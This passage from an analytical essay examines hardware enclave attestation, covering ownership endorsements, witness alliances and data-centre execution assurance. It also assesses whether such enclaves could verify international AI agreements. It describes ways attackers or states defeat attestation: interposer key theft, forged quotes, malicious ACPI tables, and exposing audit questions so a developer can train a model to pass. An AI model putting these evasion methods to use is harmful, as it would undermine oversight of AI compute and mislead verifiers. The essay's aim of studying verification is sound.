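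*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format for Intel platforms. Each POE covers one platform and should name the owner by an internet domain. The signer may be someone other than the owner, such as a service that sets up servers for the owner. Intel doesn't decide who may sign, so each relying party has to choose the signers it trusts and obtain their certificates separately. This lets a small hosting company vouch for its servers on the same terms as Google, which the Ritual essay presents as the main attraction.

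The weak point is that a POE can stay valid after the provider no longer controls the server. The format has no way to revoke a single POE before it expires. Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default, and the example in the specification runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. If the provider retires that server in June 2027 and a buyer receives it without a factory reset, the buyer can attach an interposer, extract the key and produce quotes that pass as the provider's for four more years, unless someone notices. A thief or a bribed employee could do the same. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend short lifetimes and a factory reset whenever a server changes hands. The reset gives the server a new PIID that no old POE matches.

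A reset does not stop someone who has already copied the old key from forging a quote under the old PIID and attaching a copy of the old POE, which still matches. The relying party is safe only if it asks the provider for the current POE, or if Intel has revoked the old certificate. The format has an optional field for the address of a newer POE, but does not require anyone to check it. The provider can also revoke its signing certificate, but this cancels every POE signed under it, so the specification suggests separate certificates for separate batches of servers.

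POE was not yet in general use in 2026. The specification is a draft that expires in January 2027. Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, announced the first release of Intel's tool for making POEs, which could extract the identifiers but not yet sign anything. The Ritual essay, written in the first half of the year, found no hosting company offering one. It blames Intel for describing a later version that places the POE inside the quote, because operators have little reason to build a system now that they would soon have to replace. AMD has announced no equivalent.

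### Witnesses

Some operators can't or won't sign for their own machines. For these cases, a group of companies formed the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which sends witnesses to confirm that a given processor is in a given provider's facility. The alliance records each match in a public register that members can add to but not delete from. zkVerify (2025), a member, writes that several members check and sign each entry, so no single company controls the result.

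The relying party has to trust the witnesses and assume that the machine has stayed where they saw it. Many of the members run services on such machines or sell access to them, so they have a stake in the outcome, although requiring several signatures makes it harder for one member to improperly add its own machine. Someone has to visit each processor, which the Ritual essay says does not scale. The updates that change a Secret Network machine ID may also require a new entry.

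When the essay appeared, the alliance had planned two higher levels of assurance, one cryptographic and one with continuous monitoring, but had built neither. Its website could check a quote, but outsiders couldn't yet search the register, and a blockchain program couldn't query it.

### Data-centre execution assurance

The largest cloud providers already sign some evidence of where a machine runs. Microsoft issues certificates for the virtual TPMs in Azure, which show that a machine runs there. But the main measurement in an Azure TDX quote covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's system. Microsoft has published that layer's source code but hasn't given outsiders a way to match it to the running copy. Amazon's Nitro system puts the measurement and Amazon's identity under a single, easily checked signature, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon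 insider with physical access. Google also signs certificates for its TPMs, but a TDX quote from its cloud contains nothing that ties it to one of those TPMs.

Data-centre execution assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, supplies that tie. It requires a TDX quote and a signed statement from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and it has to ensure that both come from the same computer. Otherwise, an attacker could run the virtual machine on a server in a workshop, rent a second server in an approved cloud, and forward every TPM request to the rented one. Both pieces of evidence would be genuine, like the report that the TEE.fail researchers borrowed from another machine's GPU.

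The strongest version of DCEA is for a customer who rents a whole physical server:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology records hashes of the host's software in the TPM. That software includes the hypervisor and a program that provides virtual TPMs.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes have approved values, and the physical TPM signs a hash of the key.
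3. The confidential virtual machine places the same hash in its TDX quote.
4. The relying party sends a nonce and receives both pieces of evidence. It checks the nonce, the hash of the key and the provider's certificate, and confirms that the TPM and the TDX quote agree on what the virtual machine loaded.

If the workshop server forwards a statement from the rented one, the key won't match the hash in the TDX quote. If the attacker changes the software on the rented server to hide the mismatch, that server's hashes change and the key stops working. The provider's certificate identifies the machine. Matching measurements in step 4 can't do this alone, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

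The paper includes a formal proof that DCEA behaves like an ideal enclave that can report its own location. The proof assumes that the attacker controls all the host's software but can't forge a hardware signature. A key stolen through TEE.fail makes such forgery possible. An attacker with that key could apparently rent a server in the approved cloud, collect a genuine TPM statement there, and write the matching hash and measurements into a forged TDX quote. A POE would expose this, because the forged quote would still lead to the certificate of the machine whose key was stolen, which the cloud provider never endorsed.

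Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that neither POE nor DCEA is enough alone, but for a different reason. DCEA measures the hypervisor, but POE leaves it out, and several attacks on confidential virtual machines work by manipulating it.

The researchers built a prototype on TDX servers in Google's cloud. They report that it added little delay to normal attestation and that the TPM operations were fast enough to repeat regularly. The main burden is on the cloud provider, which has to open its TPMs and startup process to customers. AMD's current servers lack the registers needed for the comparison in step 4, and Azure's extra software layer also prevents that comparison. In an ordinary managed cloud, the provider runs the virtual TPM itself, so the evidence can be trusted only if the provider is honest. The alliance has chosen DCEA as the basis for its planned cryptographic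 level.

| Remedy | Who vouches | What it shows | What it leaves open | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor list | The network's members or developers | Someone approved this platform | Where the machine is | In use |
| POE | The owner, or a signer acting for it | The platform belongs to a named owner | Whether the owner still has it, and the host's software | Draft specification and a first tool |
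| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several member companies | Witnesses found the machine in a known facility | Everything after the visit | Early, with manual checks only |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM | The virtual machine and the TPM share a server with approved software | Quotes forged with a stolen Intel key | Prototype |

### Whether trust returns to the operator

Enclaves were meant to let people use a computer without trusting its operator. If people now accept the computer only because Google or Microsoft vouches for it, the enclave may seem to have achieved nothing. One reader asked in response to the Ritual essay, "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?"

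The author replied that current enclaves fail when the attacker has the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement shows the attacker does not have it. Flashbots adds that anyone who used an enclave in a cloud was already relying on the data centre to prevent tampering. The endorsement identifies the company responsible, so it can be held accountable.

This is a good answer for cloud customers, because they still trust the provider with much less than they would without an enclave. They rely on it to guard the building and keep an accurate inventory, but they don't have to trust every administrator with remote access. Without an enclave, one of those administrators could copy a customer's memory remotely, whereas an interposer attack requires physical access to the server.

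Proof of who holds the machine helps less in networks that chose enclaves so that anyone could join without permission. According to the Ritual essay, an endorsement only moves the trust to the endorser, and full openness would need hardware that resists attacks by its owner. Research groups are working on chips that regenerate a key from tiny irregularities in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those irregularities. The project to build such a signing chip is planned to last four years, and a complete processor would take longer.

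### When the operator is the suspect

An endorsement is of little use if the operator is the party under suspicion, whether that is a competitor, a company under a secret order or a rival state. A provider can sign a truthful POE for a server and then attach an interposer to it. Witnesses are independent of the operator, but they do not watch the server after the inspection. DCEA assumes the provider does not tamper with its hardware.

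A dishonest provider may not need to touch the hardware. Google's firmware for confidential virtual machines is available as a binary but not as source code, so outsiders can confirm which file is running but can't easily tell what it does. The Ritual essay describes another route, an attack called BadAML. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables, so a relying party can't tell a harmless table from a malicious one. A provider could close this gap by publishing signed values, and customers could insist on it.

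Governments can also compel an honest provider. The essay's example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer. According to the essay, the US issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A demand for records probably could not force a company to alter a running server, but the provider controls the network, the disks and the firmware updates around the enclave.

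The essay also describes a scenario, which it labels speculative, in which a government demands processor keys from the manufacturer. This is technically feasible because Intel can calculate each server's PCK itself. With a server's PCK and the provider's cooperation, a government could place itself between the user and the enclave and answer with forged quotes. The POE would still match, because the forged quotes would lead to the real server's certificate.

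Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, makes a more modest case for enclaves. In remarks quoted in the essay, Glaze says their purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", since a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business. This deterrent depends on whistleblowers being able to speak and customers being able to leave, and the essay notes that it does not carry over to a server under a different legal system.

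Spreading machines across countries does not solve this if each machine holds the whole secret. Multi-party computation instead divides the secret among several machines, which calculate a result together without any one of them having all the data. A government would then have to compel operators in several countries at once. However, the machines must exchange messages throughout the calculation, which makes it slower, especially when they are far apart.

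## Which failures carry over to enclaves used to verify AI

In an agreement between rival states to limit AI, the operator of the machines is always a suspect. If China promised to test every very large model for dangerous abilities before using it, the United States would want to check that promise on Chinese servers that hold some of China's most valuable secrets. China would want to do the same in American data centres. An enclave looks useful here because it can sign a statement about a computation without revealing the data. The Washington think tank CNAS set out an early version of the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which suggested building governance mechanisms into AI chips so that a government could change its export rules with a software update.

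### What the machines would attest

The later proposals differ most in who owns the machine that signs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a rented cloud server so an outside auditor can test a model its developer will not hand over. An enclave on the server starts from published code, generates a key pair and attests to it. The developer encrypts the model to the enclave's key and the auditor encrypts the test questions to it, so neither sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The signed statement goes into a public log. Later users of the model can ask for an attestation that an answer came from a model with the same hash.

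The prototype ran a small Llama model in Amazon's Nitro enclaves at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Nitro had no GPU support, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on Nvidia's confidential GPUs to be much cheaper.

A treaty would also have to cover machines that belong to the inspected state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how the state's own AI chips could report on themselves. The chips would accept only approved system software. Whoever starts a job would declare whether it is training or ordinary use, and where in memory the model and data are. The system software would either compare the declaration with what the chips do or sign a log for the verifier to test later, and would then issue a certificate.

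A certificate shows that a job ran, but doesn't rule out other jobs. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that each chip keep a count of its certificates in storage that nobody can reset, or that the verifier add up the computing time the certificates cover. Suppose a state declares 8,000 chips that run for 30 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. If its certificates cover only 5 million, it has to explain the other 760,000.

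*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design that would rely less on the AI chip. A small open-source chip, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything else, with both sealed in one enclosure. It would monitor the data and instructions going in and out, and sign claims such as "this model took fewer than a given number of operations to train". The owner would keep the machine and could show the signed claim to whoever needs it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds that the device could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes international governance as the design's most distinctive use. The device is still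 only a design, and its inventors expect early versions to compromise on security.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to do without a chip that both sides trust. A device at the boundary of the data centre removes places in the traffic where someone could hide a message, and then hashes everything that passes. The verifier receives only the hashes. An optical splitter on the verifier's line lets the inspected state see every bit that leaves, so it can confirm that no secrets go with them. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the state has to produce the matching data in a protected facility, which reruns the computation. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar architecture. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that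 works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

### How the proposals treat SGX's record

None of these designs specifically requires SGX, but several of the proposals cite its history as a warning. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are probably not robust, partly because SGX has had many vulnerabilities. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Because an update can't fix a flaw in a chip's circuits, they estimate the cost of replacing the chips, which would be $120 billion for 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each.

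*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls SGX's history "cautionary", citing the Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe attacks. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and concludes that physical inspection can be deployed now, while enclaves that attest to AI workloads need research before a regulator could rely on them. Ansari also considers Intel's TDX more relevant than SGX because TDX can protect a whole training machine.

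*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) is written partly for readers who like the idea of using TEEs but can't argue for it, and who repeat "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel" to avoid seeming naive about security. The essay argues that the newer confidential virtual machines are promising because they run ordinary software and companies already sell services built on them. This reasonably answers complaints about SGX's small memory and special programming, but not the complaint about attestation, because an SGX enclave still signs every TDX quote. The essay identifies outsiders' inability to audit the hardware as the largest obstacle.

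The proposals disagree about physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues write that memory encryption denies physical attackers access to data in use, which was too optimistic. Nitro, the platform they tested, doesn't encrypt memory, and the TEE.fail researchers broke the encryption on Intel and AMD servers a few months after the paper appeared. Petrie and Aarne were more careful, judging software that relies on a TEE to be "probably not secure against sophisticated actors if they have unrestricted physical access" and noting that Nvidia didn't claim its TEE could withstand sophisticated tampering. They would still use such software between states as a stopgap, backed by seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

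### Which failures recur

The table takes seven failures from SGX's history and asks whether they can happen again in the machines that these proposals would use.

| Failure in SGX | Server enclaves | GPU enclaves | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software key theft | Can recur | Possible, none published | Intel still keeps attestation keys in an enclave that shares a processor with the owner's software. A GPU is a separate chip, but its firmware is closed to outside review. |
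| Anonymous signatures | No | No | Each quote or report leads to the certificate of one chip. |
| Slow repair | Yes | Yes | The manufacturer has to write each fix and the owner has to install it. No update fixes a flaw in the circuits. |
| Vendor shutdown | In part | In part | A verifier can check signatures alone, but needs current certificates and reference values from Intel or Nvidia. |
| Product withdrawal | Can recur | Can recur | Manufacturers decide which future chips keep the feature. |
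| Physical key theft | Yes, shown on Intel | None published | Server memory sits in open sockets. GPU memory is inside the chip's package. |
| Borrowed reports | Only in careless designs | Yes | A quote can carry a key that ties it to one connection. A GPU's report does not name the virtual machine it serves. |

The GPU column understates the risk, because trust in a GPU's report depends on the processor attached to it. A stolen processor key was enough to pass off a borrowed GPU report as part of a machine that did not exist. A verifier who cares only about AI chips therefore still has to defend the servers around them, which is why Baker and colleagues extend their doubts to the processors in the same cluster. Large training runs increase this dependence, since hundreds of servers have to attest to one another. In the guarantee-processor design, each device encrypts its outgoing data with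 one key that it shares with every recipient. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who breaks one device could use the keys it holds to read data from the devices that send to it, or to impersonate them.

Slow repair of security flaws does more harm between states than between companies. A manufacturer usually learns of a flaw months before its customers, as Intel did with the one behind SGAxe. If the manufacturer's government also learned of it, that government could exploit the flaw on its own machines while they still passed attestation. Petrie and colleagues suggest a firm deadline: the guarantee processor would stop the AI chip unless its owner installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months, whereas Intel's default allows twelve. But whoever signs those updates could shut down another country's data centres by withholding updates, and Ansari expects states that import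 their chips to resist any such power. An agreement would probably have to let several states approve updates jointly, which would take longer.

Hardware flaws take much longer to fix. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with a new built-in security feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work on the feature.

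A service could close for political reasons. Trust Authority, Intel's online checking service, already excludes customers living in mainland China. A Chinese verifier could check Intel's quotes with its own software, but would still need new status lists from Intel, an American company, every 30 days. The treaty could require a neutral body to receive and store the lists, but only Intel could sign them.

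Gloria Z gives the best reason to expect manufacturers to keep making chips with enclaves. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use enclaves to promise their customers privacy, so they have commercial reasons to fix problems that would also affect a treaty. This argument has limits, since Intel dropped SGX from PCs even though it had paying users there. A treaty that relied on market demand for enclaves would last only as long as that demand, unless it required manufacturers to keep making them.

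### Whose building the server is in

All seven failures also matter to a cloud customer. The main difference for a verifier is who has the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI affect each other, points out that the customer must trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. This is reasonable for most customers, because the provider would gain little from attacking them and lose a great deal if anyone found out.

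A state that wants to hide a training run has an interest in defeating the enclaves' protections. It controls the building, can order a company to open its servers, can forbid the staff to talk about it, and may have laboratories that take chips apart. Physical key theft requires a burglary or a bribe in a well-run cloud, but the state could have it done as routine maintenance. The remedies that companies adopted after the 2025 attacks don't help either, because the party under suspicion would sign the ownership endorsement. Baker and colleagues note that the usual ways of gaining assurance fail when chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all be working together against the verifier.

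Film studios relied on SGX to protect 4K discs on PCs that their customers controlled. A treaty verifier would likewise rely on enclaves in hardware controlled by the party it is checking, but with weaker memory encryption and a far more capable opponent.

The manufacturer is another possible source of attack, but SGX's public record doesn't cover this problem because no known attack came from Intel. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and Intel can calculate every server's provisioning certification key (PCK), so China would have to believe that the US government would never ask for one. American inspectors would face the same question about chips from Huawei, which has published its own confidential-computing design. For their own device, Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring its manufacture publish a separate list of the device keys, so that others can look for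 discrepancies.

Such a list doesn't show what else is in the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that a factory made a chip as designed and finds that no single technique offers enough protection. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by planting a weakness during manufacture than by tampering with individual chips, because a planted weakness would affect the whole production run.

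Ansari also argues that states can't tamper with chips one by one on a large scale, since probing or editing thousands of them in a laboratory would be too expensive. That is right for attacks on the chip itself, but an interposer attaches to the memory outside the chip. If TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes per machine, one technician could take the keys from 1,000 servers in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. Opening and preparing the servers would take more time, but a state could easily afford the labor and would instead be held back by the risk of getting caught.

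### What a treaty can add

Treaty partners can agree to inspect each other's servers, which a cloud customer can't demand of a provider. The first step in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, is to move AI chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. On-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections (visits the other side can demand when it suspects a violation) then cover those facilities. Baker and colleagues would also record each chip from the factory to its destruction and check random samples against the record. This matters because attestation reveals nothing about undeclared chips.

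Attestation could in principle also help track chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections, which could start immediately but need access to data centres, with chips that attest to their own location. In one method Ansari describes, trusted servers in known places send a chip a challenge and time the signed reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that the server network would cost under $1 million over several years. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a cheat who had copied the key could run the chip elsewhere and leave the copy at the declared site to answer challenges.

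The security of the keys therefore depends on inspection, and inspectors can't open every machine. Suppose a state registers 1,000 servers and inspectors open 50, chosen at random. If the state has tampered with $t$ of them, the chance that the inspectors open at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{1000-t}{50} \Big/ \binom{1000}{50}.$$

| Servers tampered with | Chance that inspectors open at least one |
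|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 50 | 93% |

The number of servers a cheat has to tamper with depends on the attestation scheme. Under EPID's unlinkable signatures, one stolen key could have signed for all 1,000 servers, and the inspectors would have had a 5% chance of opening the server it came from. If each processor has its own certificate, the verifier expects 1,000 different certificates and would see that one key had signed every quote. To falsify the records of 50 servers, a state would need 50 keys, and its chance of avoiding the inspectors would fall from 95% to 7%. The registry would also have to list which GPUs belong to which processor. Otherwise the state could use its idle GPUs to answer for busy ones.

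Small violations would often escape detection, but they may not matter much. Baker and colleagues set out to catch the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and 50 servers with eight GPUs each have only 400. A state that diverted 2,000 GPUs would have to tamper with 250 servers, and 50 inspections would almost certainly include at least one of them.

A chance of detection below 93% can still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the members of an agreement as covert adversaries, cryptography's term for cheats who would rather comply than get caught. They stay honest as long as the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what they hope to gain. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, who can try again after each failure, a covert adversary loses as soon as one attempt is discovered. Even a 5% chance of detection might be enough if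 exposure meant sanctions or the end of the agreement, though not if a state believed that a hidden model would give it a decisive lead.

All these figures assume that tampering leaves a trace, but an interposer may not leave one. If the state removes the device before the visit, the stolen keys still work, but the inspectors find a normal server and have almost no chance of detecting the theft, even if the state tapped all 1,000 machines.

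The inspectors therefore have to look for signs that someone opened the server. Petrie and Aarne point to the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and data centres already have cameras. Forcing a good seal leaves evidence that lasts until the next visit, but Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people can defeat some Cold War seals. If inspectors noticed a broken seal only half the time, their chance of catching a state that had tampered with 50 servers would drop from 93% to about 72%.

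A seal doesn't stop the state from using keys it copied before the server was sealed. Inspectors would need to seal the server and then have its owner install an update that gives the machine new keys, so that the old ones could not sign at the new patch level. TCB recovery can't protect a server that its owner is free to open, but it would help once the server is sealed. Each time a memory module failed, a technician would have to open the case in front of a witness. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in each enclosure so that it can stay shut after a few failures.

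Seals on servers suit a limited number of large sites, so the proposals combine them with consolidating chips. Other evidence can supplement the seals. Tampering with 250 servers takes people who might reveal it, and Baker and colleagues would protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff and rely on national intelligence agencies. Measurements of electricity use can also contradict a forged certificate.

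If states trust none of this, their remaining options have serious drawbacks. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that they could show each other every job their chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, but they would lose the economic benefit of the models they already have.

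### Secrecy and truth

A verification enclave has to keep the model secret and make claims about the model trustworthy. When a customer rents a server, both usually protect the customer, but in a treaty the secrecy protects the developer and the trustworthy claims protect the verifier.

The machine's location determines whether the attested claim or the model's secrecy is at risk. In the inspected state's data centre, the model is safe from the verifier, but the state can steal an attestation key and sign any claim it likes. In the verifier's data centre, the claim is sound, but the verifier could use the same attack to copy the model. The developer would receive a forged quote, conclude that it was connected to a genuine enclave, and send the model to a machine that the verifier could read.

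A stolen attestation key can also make test results misleading by exposing the test questions. Some tests work only if the developer doesn't know the questions. If the auditor sends them to a forged enclave on the developer's premises, the developer can read them and train the model to pass. A genuine enclave may later sign an accurate report of the score, even though the score is worthless.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a relying party can choose which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that this makes the result more trustworthy but the model less secure, because a single broken enclave exposes it. Suppose an auditor uses three platforms, each with an independent 10% chance of having been broken, and accepts a score only when all three agree. Faking a score then requires breaking all three, which has a probability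 of 0.1%, but the chance that at least one leaks the model is about 27%. In practice the risks are not independent, since TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD servers.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to recover from. A verifier who doubts a score can rerun the test on better hardware, as long as the developer has kept the model and the data, but a developer whose model has leaked can't get it back. An enclave with a known weakness may therefore be acceptable for checking a claim that someone can recheck later, but not for holding a secret model on a rival's premises.

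At a jointly held site, the verifier protects the accuracy of the result and the inspected state protects its model, whereas an enclave relies on one chip for both. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" for rerunning samples of the inspected state's work. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers. The inspected state controls the outer room, supervises the operators and limits what information leaves, perhaps to a single yes or no. It may also have to shield the room against radio signals. Neither side has to trust the other's attestation, although enclaves inside the room could add a further layer of protection.

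The cluster can stay small because the verifier needs to rerun only a sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. Their design still needs physical monitoring to make sure that no unmonitored cable leaves the data centre and that nobody hides a transmitter in the facility that reruns the work.
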